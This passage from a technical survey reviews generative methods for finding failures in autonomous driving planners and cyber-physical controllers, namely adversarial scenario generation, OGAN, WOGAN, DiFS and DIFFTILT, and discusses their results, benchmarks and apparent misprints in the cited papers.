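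In *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, Kim and Choi (2026) insert a new vehicle at the moment of impact rather than steering an existing one into an accident. They choose a place and time that are plausible under a learned traffic model, then use a conditional VAE to generate the vehicle's earlier movement backwards in time.

### Attacks on learned planners

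Many successors to STRIVE still test hand-written planners. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025), for example, uses a replayed path, constant velocity and a simple car-following rule. Two studies from 2026 report results for neural planners.

Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, use a diffusion model of traffic trained on nuPlan, a collection of 1,500 hours of driving. As the model generates the attacker's trajectory, they add the gradient of a cost function that rewards braking or cutting in ahead of the planner's car. They object that STRIVE generates its scenes in open loop. STRIVE's other vehicles do follow fixed paths during each run, but its rule-based planner reacts to them. In Pal and colleagues' simulation, the attacker also reacts to the planner throughout the run.

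Pal and colleagues tested Diffusion Planner, a published neural planner, and their own modified version of it. Under attack, the rate of at-fault collisions rose from 4 per cent to 23 per cent for one planner and 26 per cent for the other. The modified version had a higher overall driving score in ordinary traffic but a lower one under attack. The three-point difference in collision rates means little because the sample was only 25 hand-selected scenes. They also did not search for a safe path in each scene.

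Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a more detailed test in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, with confidence intervals and a stricter check of avoidability. Their nuScenes experiments start with five seconds of traffic generated by CTG++, an existing diffusion model. A language model can draft the STL requirements from a description of the attack, but the main experiments use a fixed library.

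For a braking attack, the car in front must brake so hard that the planner's car would hit it if it continued as before. The optimiser makes the smallest change to the front car that achieves this. It then fixes that car's path and looks for a response that satisfies, among other conditions,

$$\Box_{[t^*+0.6,\,5]}\big(d(t) > 0.05\big),$$

where $d$ is the gap in metres and $t^*$ the moment when the braking becomes observable. Until 0.6 seconds after $t^*$, the planner's car must continue as before. This delay removes the advance knowledge that made STRIVE's test too generous.

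The response search still uses the attacker's future motion, so Zeng and colleagues added a check that doesn't. In all 284 valid scenes from their main comparison, a car that waited for the reaction delay and then only braked in its lane avoided the collision. It never needed to brake harder than 2.0 metres per second squared, which is fairly gentle.

They then ran two neural planners four times in each of 100 valid nuScenes scenes. A planner fails if it is at fault in a collision or leaves the drivable area. The table shows these results alongside the others, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets where available.

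| Attack | Planner | Failures, original scenes | Failures, attacked scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | Rule-based | 1.2% | 27.4% |
| Guided diffusion | Diffusion Planner | 4% | 23% |
| Guided diffusion | Modified Diffusion Planner | 4% | 26% |
| STL edits | Diffusion Planner | 0% (0–1) | 6% (2–10) |
| STL edits | Flow Planner | 2% (0–5) | 17% (11–24) |

STRIVE adapts each attack to the planner under test and counts every collision, including those without a solution. Zeng and colleagues design the attack against a car that doesn't react, then test both planners on the same scene. A search adapted to each planner would probably find more failures. The lower rates in the last two rows therefore do not show that neural planners are safer than STRIVE's rule-based one.

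The failure rates also depend on how severe the attack is required to be. For the braking scenes, Zeng and colleagues also required the front car to brake to a standstill and leave less room to stop. The median braking needed to avoid a collision rose from 0.5 to 2.0 metres per second squared. Flow Planner failed in 42 per cent of the 64 scenes that remained valid, compared with 13 per cent under the original requirement. Diffusion Planner's rate rose only from 8 to 11 per cent.

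The learned traffic model plays a smaller part here than in STRIVE. Zeng and colleagues first tried to apply their requirements while the diffusion model was generating the scene, but the model's next step pulled the vehicles back towards ordinary driving. They now edit the finished scene, with no likelihood penalty, and rely on small changes and physical limits for realism. On nuScenes, the attackers' accelerations differed from recorded driving about twice as much after the edit as before it. A learned model was evidently not essential for finding failures. In a second experiment, which took the surrounding traffic straight from recordings, failures rose by similar amounts, from 3 to 13 per cent for Diffusion Planner and from 4 to 18 per cent for Flow Planner.

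Zeng and colleagues also trained Diffusion Planner further on 1,121 of their highway scenes. Its failure rate on a separate set of difficult scenes fell from 36.8 to 34.0 per cent, although that set included scenes chosen because the comparison planner had failed on them. Training it to keep a gap of 1.5 seconds to the attacker lowered the rate to 26.7 per cent, but the planner then drove more cautiously and covered about 3 per cent less distance in the unedited versions of the test scenes.

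## GANs trained to produce failures: OGAN and WOGAN

The generators in the previous sections learned from recordings or simulator pictures of ordinary inputs. A GAN can instead learn from test results to produce inputs that are likely to cause failures, whether or not they look real. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2025) describes OGAN, a falsifier of this kind. OGAN uses no recordings, and its networks start each task untrained.

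DFV freezes a trained generator and searches for a latent vector that causes a violation. OGAN instead adjusts its generator's weights until the generator turns random vectors into failing tests.

### Robustness between 0 and 1

OGAN converts the robustness $\rho$ of each run to a common scale:

$$\bar\rho = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \rho \leq 0, \\ \rho / \rho_{\max} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

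A run that violates the requirement scores 0, however large the violation, and a run that passes by almost the largest possible margin scores near 1. Scoring all violations the same is not a problem if the search stops at the first one.

The largest margin, $\rho_{\max}$, depends on which part of the requirement decided the result. Suppose a car's speed must stay below 50 for the first ten seconds, or its engine must exceed 2,700 revolutions per minute at some point in the run. In one run, the speed peaks at 5 during those ten seconds and the engine peaks at 1,000 revolutions per minute. The speed decides the result with a margin of 45 out of a possible 50, so the score is 0.9. Dividing by the largest possible engine margin, 2,100, would give 0.02, and the run would seem close to failure. This scaling reduces the problem of mixed units that Corso and colleagues describe, but an engineer has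 to declare a range for every output in the requirement as well as for every input.

### The loop

An input is a list of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each constant segment of each signal. The generator $G$ turns a vector $u$ of 20 random numbers into such a list, and the discriminator $D$ predicts the list's score.

1. Draw 75 inputs at random, run them on the system and record their scores.
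2. Start with fresh networks and train $D$ on all the tests so far, so that it predicts the score from the input.
3. Freeze $D$ and train $G$ to minimise the average of $L(D(G(u)), 0)$ over random vectors $u$, where $L$ measures how far the predicted score is from 0.
4. Generate candidate inputs and use $D$ to choose one with a low predicted score.
5. Run that input on the system. If its score is 0, stop. Otherwise, add the result to the collection and return to step 2.

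In step 4, OGAN accepts a candidate if its predicted score is below a threshold, which is 0.05 after the first candidate, 0.0975 after the second, 0.143 after the third, and so on towards 1. Suppose the first three candidates have predicted scores of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.25. None is accepted until the third has been generated, when 0.12 falls below the threshold and OGAN simulates only that candidate.

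The loss $L$ compares predicted and actual scores after a transformation that stretches both ends of the scale. The loss is about 50 times as large for predicting 0.05 when a test scored 0.01 as for predicting 0.54 when it scored 0.50. This suits a discriminator used mainly to separate low scores from high ones.

OGAN's discriminator is a surrogate model, like the networks that Kundu and colleagues attack in place of a simulator. It receives no real inputs, whereas an ordinary GAN's discriminator compares generated inputs with real ones. Peltomäki and Porres consider Bayesian optimisation the method most similar to theirs, since it also refines a model of the robustness after each run. OGAN uses a trained generator to produce the next test instead of searching this model with an optimiser.

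The surrogate is not very accurate. For a magnet with a neural controller, its predictions were off by about 0.25 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The search can still succeed if the lowest predictions fall in roughly the right region.

Running the generator's own tests and learning from them matters more. When Peltomäki and Porres trained the discriminator only on random tests in one experiment, OGAN's success rate fell from 48 to 4 per cent on a requirement that forbids a car to hold a speed between 50 and 60 from the 10th second to the 30th. This happened even though, after the initial phase, the altered version ran two simulations for each one counted.

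### Results on the competition benchmarks

The benchmarks come from the ARCH-COMP falsification competition. The table shows the percentage of 50 attempts that found a violation, with at most 300 runs per attempt. The version of S-TaLiRo compared here uses Bayesian optimisation. The tool zlscheck follows gradients through the system's internal equations, which the other methods cannot access.

| System and requirement | Random | S-TaLiRo | zlscheck | OGAN |
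|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, 3% tolerance | 86 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Magnet, 4% tolerance | 0 | 8 | 100 | 24 |
| Car, speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Car, speed below 35 for 4 s | 50 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Car, speed below 50 for 8 s | 16 | 78 | 10 | 100 |
| Car, speed below 65 for 20 s | 28 | 84 | 4 | 96 |
| F-16, no collision with the ground | 0 | 14 | 0 | 36 |
| Fuel control, mixture settles in time | 42 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

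The last three car requirements apply only if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for the whole run.

OGAN compares well with the other tools overall, though no tool is best in every case. On a harder requirement for a line of five cars, OGAN failed to find a violation in every attempt, even with 1,500 runs. The comparison does not include FReaK, the strongest tool in the 2025 results.

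The levitating magnet is the only system in the table that Peltomäki and Porres describe as having a neural controller. They left out the steam condenser, which has a recurrent network, because at most one tool in the 2023 competition had found an input that violated its requirement. OGAN could not find one.

On the magnet with the 3 per cent tolerance, OGAN was hardly better than random sampling. Successful attempts took 76 runs on average with OGAN and 86 with random sampling, and there was no significant difference in a statistical test that also counted the failed attempts. OGAN also needed more time, 188 seconds per attempt compared with 122, because training took about two thirds as long as simulation. For a simulator that needs several minutes per run, the training time would matter little.

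The 4 per cent tolerance is harder to violate and gives better evidence for OGAN. OGAN succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts, while random sampling always failed. With a limit of 1,500 runs, OGAN succeeded in seven of ten attempts, after about 608 runs on average. ARIsTEO, which also builds a surrogate, succeeded in five of ten. ATheNA, which combines the usual robustness with a hand-written measure, succeeded in one of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show that OGAN is better than ARIsTEO.

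### One GAN for each requirement

Engineers often want to test several requirements at once. A search that tracks only the lowest of their robustness values misses changes in the others. In *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks*, Peltomäki and Porres (2022) therefore train a separate GAN for each requirement.

Training the GANs for all the requirements after every test takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm uses an idea from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to balance trying each of several slot machines against playing the one that has paid best. After a warm-up period that uses every GAN, the algorithm counts how often each requirement has had the lowest robustness. If the counts for three requirements are 6, 3 and 1, it picks their GANs with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. It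 trains only the chosen GAN, uses it to generate the next test, and updates the counts after the run.

They compared three versions on a mathematical function with three inputs and three outputs, each of which had to stay above zero. Each version had 50 attempts of at most 80 runs each. A single GAN for the lowest output succeeded in 32 per cent of attempts. Separate GANs that all trained at every step succeeded in 78 per cent, and the bandit version succeeded in 92 per cent. The difference between the last two is only borderline significant.

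The function's shape may explain why the single GAN did poorly. Only the third output can fall below zero, and it does so when all three inputs are close to 7. When they are all about 4.7, the first output reaches its minimum of 5. Moving the inputs from there towards 7 first raises the lowest output to about 8, so a search that uses only this value can get stuck.

The experiment involved no physical system or neural controller. Peltomäki and Porres also tested the single-GAN version on the car with automatic transmission, with the three requirements about low engine speed combined into one. It succeeded in all 50 attempts, after 22.8 runs on average, 20 of which were reserved for random sampling. They attribute this to a newly trained generator's tendency to produce values near the middle of each range. Its first test is therefore almost a constant signal, and such signals easily violate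 these requirements. The same tendency may have helped OGAN on the corresponding rows of the table.

### WOGAN and the search for varied failures

OGAN's training favours tests that resemble one another. That is acceptable when one violation is enough, but several different violations can help an engineer find the cause of a fault. WOGAN aims to produce a varied set. *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems* (Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres, 2022) introduced it to generate roads on which a car leaves its lane despite its lane-assistance system. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2024) gives the full account.

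WOGAN uses a Wasserstein GAN, a design that measures the distance between two distributions by the least effort needed to reshape one into the other. If the generator omits a tenth of the target inputs, a tenth of its output has to move to where they lie, so the distance grows with both the missing share and how far away it is. This gives the generator a clearer reason to cover every kind of input than an ordinary GAN's objective does. In place of a discriminator, a network called the critic learns a function $f$ that estimates this distance:

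$$\max_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{low-scoring tests}}\big[f(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[f(G(u))\big],$$

where $f$ may not change faster than its input. The generator trains to make this difference small.

WOGAN's critic compares generated inputs with a set of examples, as in an ordinary GAN, but the examples are earlier tests that scored low. After the initial random tests, WOGAN draws these examples from the lower-scoring half of its collection. This share shrinks to the lowest tenth as the budget runs out, so the examples gradually get closer to failures. A third network, the analyzer, predicts scores and filters candidates as OGAN's discriminator does.

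To measure variety, Peltomäki and Porres group similar tests into clusters and divide the number of clusters by the number of tests. For the magnet, two tests are similar if each of their three reference values differs by at most 0.05. On the 3 per cent requirement, 1,500 random tests had a diversity score of 0.996, and 1,500 WOGAN tests had a score of 0.663. Some loss of diversity is inevitable when a generator concentrates on a small region. WOGAN's tests came closer to failure: three quarters of them had a robustness below about 0.16, compared with 0.46 for random tests. However, their first quartile was 0.084, which is above zero and implies that typically fewer than one in four violated the requirement.

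The next table gives the percentage of test sets that contained a violation, followed by the average number of clusters among the violating tests. The paper defines the cluster figure as a ratio, but values far above 1 must be counts. Each set had 1,500 tests, or 300 for the lane-keeping system.

| System and requirement | Random | WOGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet, 3% tolerance | 100 / 11.0 | 100 / 25.8 |
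| Magnet, 4% tolerance | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0.0 |
| Car, speed below 35 for 4 s | 98 / 4.2 | 100 / 451.4 |
| Car, speed below 50 for 8 s | 74 / 1.2 | 100 / 135.1 |
| F-16, no collision with the ground | 6 / 0.1 | 0 / 0 |
| Fuel control, mixture settles in time | 90 / 2.7 | 42 / 2.2 |
| Lane keeping, roads with nine bends | 100 / 7.0 | 100 / 14.3 |

WOGAN's generators produced tests for this comparison after training on an equal number of runs, whereas the tools in the 2023 competition had 1,500 runs in total. Despite this advantage, WOGAN found a violation of the magnet's 4 per cent requirement in only one of 50 test sets, while OGAN found one in seven of ten attempts. The analyzer caused the poor results on fuel control because its predictions were inaccurate near zero and it filtered out failing tests. Without it, the success rate was 96 per cent.

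The 451 clusters for the car probably overstate the variety of the faults. Each test consists of 12 numbers, six for the throttle and six for the brake, each applied for five seconds. Only the first throttle and brake values can affect the car's speed in the first four seconds. The other ten matter only because the engine must stay below 3,000 revolutions per minute. Two tests with the same opening and different braking 20 seconds later count as different counter-examples, although the same fault may have caused both. Peltomäki and Porres say their measure covers the variety of inputs, not of the system's behaviour.

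The magnet is again the only system in this comparison that they describe as having a neural controller. They do not say whether the driving program in the lane-keeping simulator is a neural network.

### Modelling data and modelling failures

Let $p(x)$ be the density of real inputs and $F$ the set of inputs that cause a violation. A generator trained on recordings approximates $p(x)$. WOGAN's generator is instead meant to sample uniformly from $F$, so a failing input that drivers produce every day gets the same weight as one that no driver would ever produce. If both pedals are pressed hard in half of $F$, the same will be true of half of an ideal WOGAN generator's tests.

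In the competition benchmarks, only the declared ranges and the fixed signal format keep the tests plausible. These limits still allow the car's throttle and brake to be at their maximum at the same time. They are probably enough for the magnet, since a reference between 1 and 3 that changes twice in 40 seconds is an ordinary command.

The lane-keeping tests also have hand-written rules. A road may not cross itself or contain bends that are too sharp, and WOGAN discards every road that breaks them. WOGAN took 10.8 seconds to generate a valid road with nine bends, compared with 1.0 for random sampling. Peltomäki and Porres acknowledge that their generators have difficulty producing valid roads. This may be because the sharpest permitted bends are the most likely to make the car leave its lane, so learning to cause failures pushes the generator towards the limit on sharpness.

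Declared ranges would do almost nothing to keep the test inputs realistic for a controller that reads images. Each pixel can take any value from black to white, so 75 random pictures would all be noise. The discriminator would learn how the controller responds to noise, and the generator would learn to produce more of it.

### Putting a data-trained generator behind the search

The two kinds of generator can work in sequence. An engineer first trains a generator $G_{\text{data}}$ on recordings and freezes it. OGAN's generator $H$ then produces a latent vector $z = H(u)$ instead of an input, and $G_{\text{data}}$ turns $z$ into the pictures or traffic that the controller receives. The discriminator predicts the score from $z$, and the rest of the loop stays the same.

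The training of $H$ needs one addition. The last layer of OGAN's generator confines each output to an interval, so the latent vectors would lie in a box, with the problem of remote corners that affected DFV. A penalty can keep them within a radius $r$ where $G_{\text{data}}$ has had training:

$$\min_H\ \mathbb{E}_u\Big[L\big(D(H(u)),\, 0\big) + \lambda \max\big(0,\ \lVert H(u) \rVert - r\big)^2\Big].$$

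The taxiing aircraft would be a suitable test case. Its 16-second run has 34 unknowns, or four if one latent vector is used throughout, and both numbers are within the range of 3 to 40 in OGAN's benchmarks. The score would be the robustness of the ten-metre requirement divided by 10, or 0 if the aircraft crossed the limit. OGAN fixes all its inputs before a run begins, which is not a problem here because the conditional generator combines the chosen latent vectors with the aircraft's current state.

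Such a combination could miss failures in two ways. The search can't reach inputs that $G_{\text{data}}$ can't generate, and if $H$ converges on one kind of failure, the engineer won't see the others. Replacing OGAN with WOGAN could help with the second problem but not the first.

None of the papers on OGAN and WOGAN tests this arrangement. In 2025, Peltomäki and Porres knew of no other falsifier for cyber-physical systems that used a generative model, but diffusion-based falsifiers have since been tested on the same benchmarks. The closest approach to this arrangement is Peng and colleagues' diffusion model, which supplies latent vectors to STRIVE's data-trained VAE. An experiment with the taxiing aircraft should compare OGAN with random sampling and Bayesian optimisation in the same latent space. With only four unknowns, either alternative might find the failures as quickly as OGAN, and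 random sampling would need no training during the search.

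## Diffusion models: weighing failures by how likely they are

OGAN stops at its first violation, and an ideal WOGAN generator gives every failing input the same weight, so neither method shows which failures are likely in use. Diffusion models can generate failures roughly in proportion to their probability, or keep a search for a single failure close to probable inputs.

### How a diffusion model works

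A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. Most work builds on the version that Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel published in 2020. Training takes an example $x_0$, such as a list of sensor errors over a run, and mixes it with standard normal noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_k = \sqrt{a_k}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_k}\,\varepsilon.$$

The fixed numbers $a_k$ fall from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, often the thousandth, where almost nothing of the example remains. A network $\varepsilon_\theta(x_k, k)$ learns to predict the noise from the mixture by minimising the squared error. To generate a new example, the program starts with pure noise and goes through the steps in reverse, removing part of the predicted noise and adding a little fresh noise at each step.

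A diffusion model's loss, like a VAE's, includes every training example, so the model is less likely than a GAN to leave out whole kinds of input. Each sampling step requires another pass through the network, which is why the diffusion models in the earlier comparisons were so slow.

### The distribution of failures

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks in safety validation: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Sampling from the failure distribution is a fourth. If $p(x)$ is the density of disturbances in ordinary use and a run fails when its robustness $\rho(x)$ is 0 or less, this distribution is

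$$p(x \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[\rho(x) \leq 0]\;p(x)}{P(\text{failure})}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for failing runs and 0 for all others, so the formula removes the safe runs and leaves the proportions among the failures unchanged. Suppose gusts cause a crash in one run in 10,000 and a sensor dropout causes one in a million. Of 1,000 samples from the failure distribution, about 990 would be crashes caused by gusts and 10 would be crashes caused by dropouts. An engineer would know to repair the response to gusts first, but could not tell from the samples alone how often the aircraft crashes.

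*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) treated this as a Bayesian inference problem, using a model of the system's dynamics. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) introduced DiFS, which needs only a simulator it can run.

### DiFS: lowering the threshold step by step

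A diffusion model could learn the failure distribution directly from a large collection of failures, but no such collection exists for a well-designed system. DiFS builds the collection as it trains. Its diffusion model takes the desired robustness as an extra input, so it can learn from runs that only came close to failing.

1. Draw 10,000 disturbances from $p(x)$, simulate them and record their robustness.
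2. Set the threshold at the median robustness, and train the model on all the pairs of disturbance and robustness.
3. Generate 10,000 new disturbances, each for a desired robustness drawn uniformly between the failure level and the current threshold.
4. Simulate them, add the results to the collection, and compute a new threshold from the median of this batch.
5. Retrain on the collected runs whose robustness was at or below the previous threshold, then return to step 3. Stop when the threshold reaches the failure level, which means that at least half of the latest batch failed.

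For the hardest test problem, the threshold is the 30th percentile instead of the median.

On a test problem where failures have a probability of 3.6 in a million, Delecki and colleagues needed four rounds on average with the robustness input and eight without it. If each round only reproduced the lower half of the previous one, reaching a failure would take about 18 rounds, so even the model without the robustness input must have generated inputs more extreme than a typical sample from its training set.

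That is useful for finding failures but could distort their proportions. Most of the training data come from earlier versions of the model, and DiFS has no step that reweights them to match $p(x)$. If the model were exact at every robustness level, its disturbances would already have the right proportions, but a real model makes errors, and later rounds train on samples that contain those errors.

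### Five test problems

Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on a two-dimensional mathematical example and four simulated systems. They estimated the failure probabilities by plain random sampling.

| System | Unknowns | Failure | Reported probability | Random runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical example | 2 | Point falls in one of two corners | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 million |
| Pendulum | 100 | Leans more than 30 degrees | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 million |
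| Car at an intersection | 96 | Comes too close to another car | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 million |
| Lunar lander | 400 | Lands outside its pad | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 billion |
| F-16 | 1,200 | Hits the ground | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 million |

The first probability appears to be a misprint. Both coordinates are standard normal, and a point fails if its first coordinate is at least 3 in magnitude and its second is at least 3. The probability is therefore 0.0027 × 0.00135, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the reported figure.

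The lander shows why random sampling is impractical. Two billion random runs took 520 days of sampling time and produced roughly 1,100 failures. DiFS was limited to 100,000 runs, in which random sampling would probably have found no failures. After training, more than 66 per cent of the disturbances that DiFS generated for the lander and the F-16 caused a failure.

A high failure rate alone says little about variety, since a model could generate the same failure every time. Delecki and colleagues therefore compared 1,000 generated failures with 1,000 from random sampling, using two measures that Naeem and colleagues had proposed in 2020. Around each true failure $x_i$, draw a ball $B_i$ that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other true failures. With $N$ true failures and $M$ generated failures $y_j$, density and coverage are

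$$D = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[y_j \in B_i], \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\text{some } y_j \in B_i].$$

Density is close to 1 if the generated failures lie where true failures are common, and it can exceed 1 if they are concentrated where true failures are most common. Coverage is the share of true failures that have a generated failure nearby. If a pendulum falls left as often as right and a generator produces only falls to the left, the generator's density could still be about 1, but its coverage would be at most about one half.

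DiFS had higher density and coverage than the cross-entropy method and adaptive stress testing on all five problems. The cross-entropy method fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to the most promising inputs. Adaptive stress testing is the reinforcement learning method that made the taxiing aircraft leave its taxiway. Both methods' coverage stayed below 0.5 on the mathematical example, the pendulum and the lander, which all have more than one kind of failure. Adaptive stress testing also had a high failure rate on the lander, but it is designed to find the single most likely failure, so it tends to find the same one repeatedly.

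On the mathematical example, DiFS scored 0.998 for density and 0.839 for coverage. A perfect sampler would score about 0.97 for coverage, because with $k = 5$ and equal numbers of true and generated failures, there is a 1 in 32 chance that the five nearest neighbours of a true failure are all other true failures. DiFS therefore missed a modest part of the distribution even in two dimensions.

Both measures require true failures for comparison, which an engineer testing a new system doesn't have. The engineer can easily compute the failure rate, but checking coverage would take the months of random sampling that DiFS is meant to avoid.

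### A hand-written idea of what is likely

DiFS weighs failures by $p(x)$, which Delecki and colleagues specified by hand as independent normal noise at every time step. High density means that the generated failures resemble those caused by this noise, which may differ from the noise in real sensors.

Assuming independence makes a persistent error look far too unlikely, as it did with the latent vectors in the taxiing search. A badly calibrated sensor, for example, might read one standard deviation too high throughout a run of 200 steps. The average of 200 independent errors has a standard deviation of only 0.071, so an average error of 1 lies 14 standard deviations from zero and has a probability of about $10^{-45}$. DiFS would hardly ever generate this failure, although the sensor would cause it on every flight.

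A learned prior could avoid this problem. The algorithm needs samples from $p(x)$ but not its density, so recorded disturbances, or the output of a generator trained on them, could replace the normal noise. For camera-driven controllers, the disturbance could be the latent vector of a frozen image generator. Delecki and colleagues didn't try either idea, and their test systems (a pendulum, car, lander and aircraft) all use conventional control rules rather than neural controllers.

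### Common failures can hide rare ones

DiFS learns one failure distribution for each test problem. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to generate failures at an intersection from any initial traffic state. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) gives detailed results for a car with a simple speed controller that enters the intersection from the south while another vehicle arrives from one of the four roads. The diffusion model generates 23 successive errors in the other vehicle's measured position and speed.

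Wang and colleagues first trained a single model for all four directions. Collisions with vehicles from the north were common enough to dominate the training data, and the model underrepresented the others. Some of this imbalance is correct, since rare failures should make up a small share of samples from the failure distribution, but an engineer may still want to see them. Wang and colleagues solved the problem by training a separate model for each direction, which works only if the tester knows in advance which groups to separate.

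They also replaced the 1,000 steps with a single step, because they wanted the car to generate possible failures while driving. They trained the one-step model against a discriminator, as in a GAN, and to match the original model's output. It generates 1,000 samples in 0.28 seconds instead of 25. Each cell below gives the figure for 1,000 steps, then for one step.

| Other vehicle comes from | Failure rate | Density | Coverage |
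|---|---|---|---|
| East | 1.6% / 1.6% | 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.78 / 0.58 |
| West | 0.9% / 1.4% | 0.87 / 0.72 | 0.43 / 0.31 |
| North | 0.5% / 2.3% | 0.96 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.20 |
| South | 21.3% / 26.7% | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.74 |

The one-step model found more failures per sample than the original for the north, but they were less than a quarter as varied. Its coverage for the east fell substantially, from 0.78 to 0.58, although Wang and colleagues describe its density and coverage as close to the original's in all three directions other than north.

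The failure rates are far below those of DiFS, partly because the task is harder. The vehicles' starting positions and speeds vary, the other driver behaves randomly, and only a collision counts as a failure, whereas in the DiFS intersection a small gap was enough. The rates are still far above those of random sampling, which took about 800 million runs to produce 5,020 collisions, or about six per million.

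A planner that uses the one-step model to anticipate collisions crashed 11 times in 130,000 runs, compared with 29 for the original speed controller. The original controller's rate, 223 collisions per million runs, is about 35 times the rate in the large random sample. Wang and colleagues say the controller had the same configuration, and they do not explain the difference.

### Tilting a distribution towards failure

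DiFS needs tens of thousands of simulations. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, describe a method for finding one violation in a few dozen, after an initial phase of training on random runs. Their diffusion model learns the joint distribution $p(x, y)$ of an input signal $x$ and the system's response $y$. A second network, the surrogate, estimates a score $S(x, y)$ that is higher when the robustness is lower. The search then samples from the tilted density

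$$p_\beta(x,y) = \frac{p(x,y)\,e^{\beta S(x,y)}}{Z(\beta)},$$

where $Z(\beta)$ makes the total probability 1 and $\beta$ sets the strength of the tilt. At $\beta = 0$ this is the original distribution, called the prior. As $\beta$ grows, high-scoring inputs become more common.

Khandait and colleagues prove that no other distribution with the same expected score lies closer to the prior. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log(q/p)]$, which also appears in the VAE's loss. A short calculation shows why. Since $\log(p_\beta/p) = \beta S - \log Z(\beta)$, any distribution $q$ satisfies

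$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\beta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[S] - \log Z(\beta).$$

If $q$ has the same expected score as $p_\beta$, only the first term on the right can differ between them. That term is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p_\beta$.

A simple case shows the trade-off. Suppose the prior is a standard normal distribution over a single number $x$, the score is $x$ itself, and a run fails when $x$ is at least 3. The tilt then moves the centre of the distribution from 0 to $\beta$ without changing its width, and the divergence from the prior is $\beta^2/2$. The fourth column gives the smallest divergence possible for any distribution with the same failure rate.

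| $\beta$ | Failure probability | Divergence | Smallest possible divergence | Average $x$ among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 0 | 0 | 3.28 |
| 2 | 16% | 2 | 0.6 | 3.52 |
| 3 | 50% | 4.5 | 2.6 | 3.80 |
| 5 | 98% | 12.5 | 6.3 | 5.06 |

The tilt is optimal for a given expected score but not for a given failure probability. Multiplying the probability of every failing input by the same factor can give a distribution that fails half the time at a divergence of only 2.6. The tilt gives extra weight to the most extreme failures. The average failing input is 3.28 under the prior but 5.06 under the tilt with $\beta = 5$, a value the prior would almost never produce. The failure distribution that DiFS targets has a divergence of 6.6 and contains no safe runs. The tilted density has the advantage that a search can sample from it with an approximate score, without first locating the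 failures.

### When a tilt helps

Tilting raises the failure probability only if failures tend to score higher than safe runs. The main theorem gives a sufficient condition, which is that for every score $s$, the share of failures scoring above $s$ is at least as large as the share of safe runs scoring above $s$. The scores therefore need to rank runs well but don't need to predict robustness accurately.

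Two other conditions appear to contain misprints. The assumption numbered (9) is supposed to express that the score is positively correlated with failure, but as printed it reads

$$\sup_{\text{safe runs}} S > \sup_{\text{failures}} S.$$

Some safe run would then score higher than every failure, so a very strong tilt would concentrate on safe runs. The inequality sign is probably reversed. The main theorem does not depend on this inequality because it has its own condition.

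According to the first corollary, the failure probability approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows, provided that the lowest score of any failure exceeds the lowest score of any safe run. This condition is too weak. If failures score between 1 and 2 and safe runs between 0 and 10, the condition holds, but a strong tilt would select safe runs with scores near 10. An earlier proposition has the correct condition, that the lowest score of any failure exceeds the highest score of any safe run.

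Khandait and colleagues also argue that tilting inputs and responses together overcomes a limit on methods that choose only inputs. If an input causes a failure in 10 per cent of runs, choosing it every time can't raise the failure rate above 10 per cent, whereas a tilted joint model can always generate that input with a failing response. But only the input goes to the simulator, whose own response will still fail in 10 per cent of runs, so the joint model overcomes the limit only in its own samples. Deterministic systems have no such limit, and the paper shows that for them, tilting the joint distribution is equivalent to tilting the inputs alone.

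Because the joint model predicts the response, the search can follow the gradient of the score without differentiating the simulator. As with other surrogate methods, checking predicted violations on the original simulator rules out false ones.

### The search and its results

The diffusion model trains once for each system, on 500 or 4,000 random runs, and the search reuses it for every requirement. The program first simulates up to 16 unguided samples and trains the surrogate on the results. It then generates a group of candidates, nudging each reverse step in the direction $\beta\nabla S$. It picks one candidate with probability proportional to $e^{\beta S}$, simulates it and retrains the surrogate. Both the generation and the choice apply the tilt, so with many candidates the effective strength is closer to $2\beta$.

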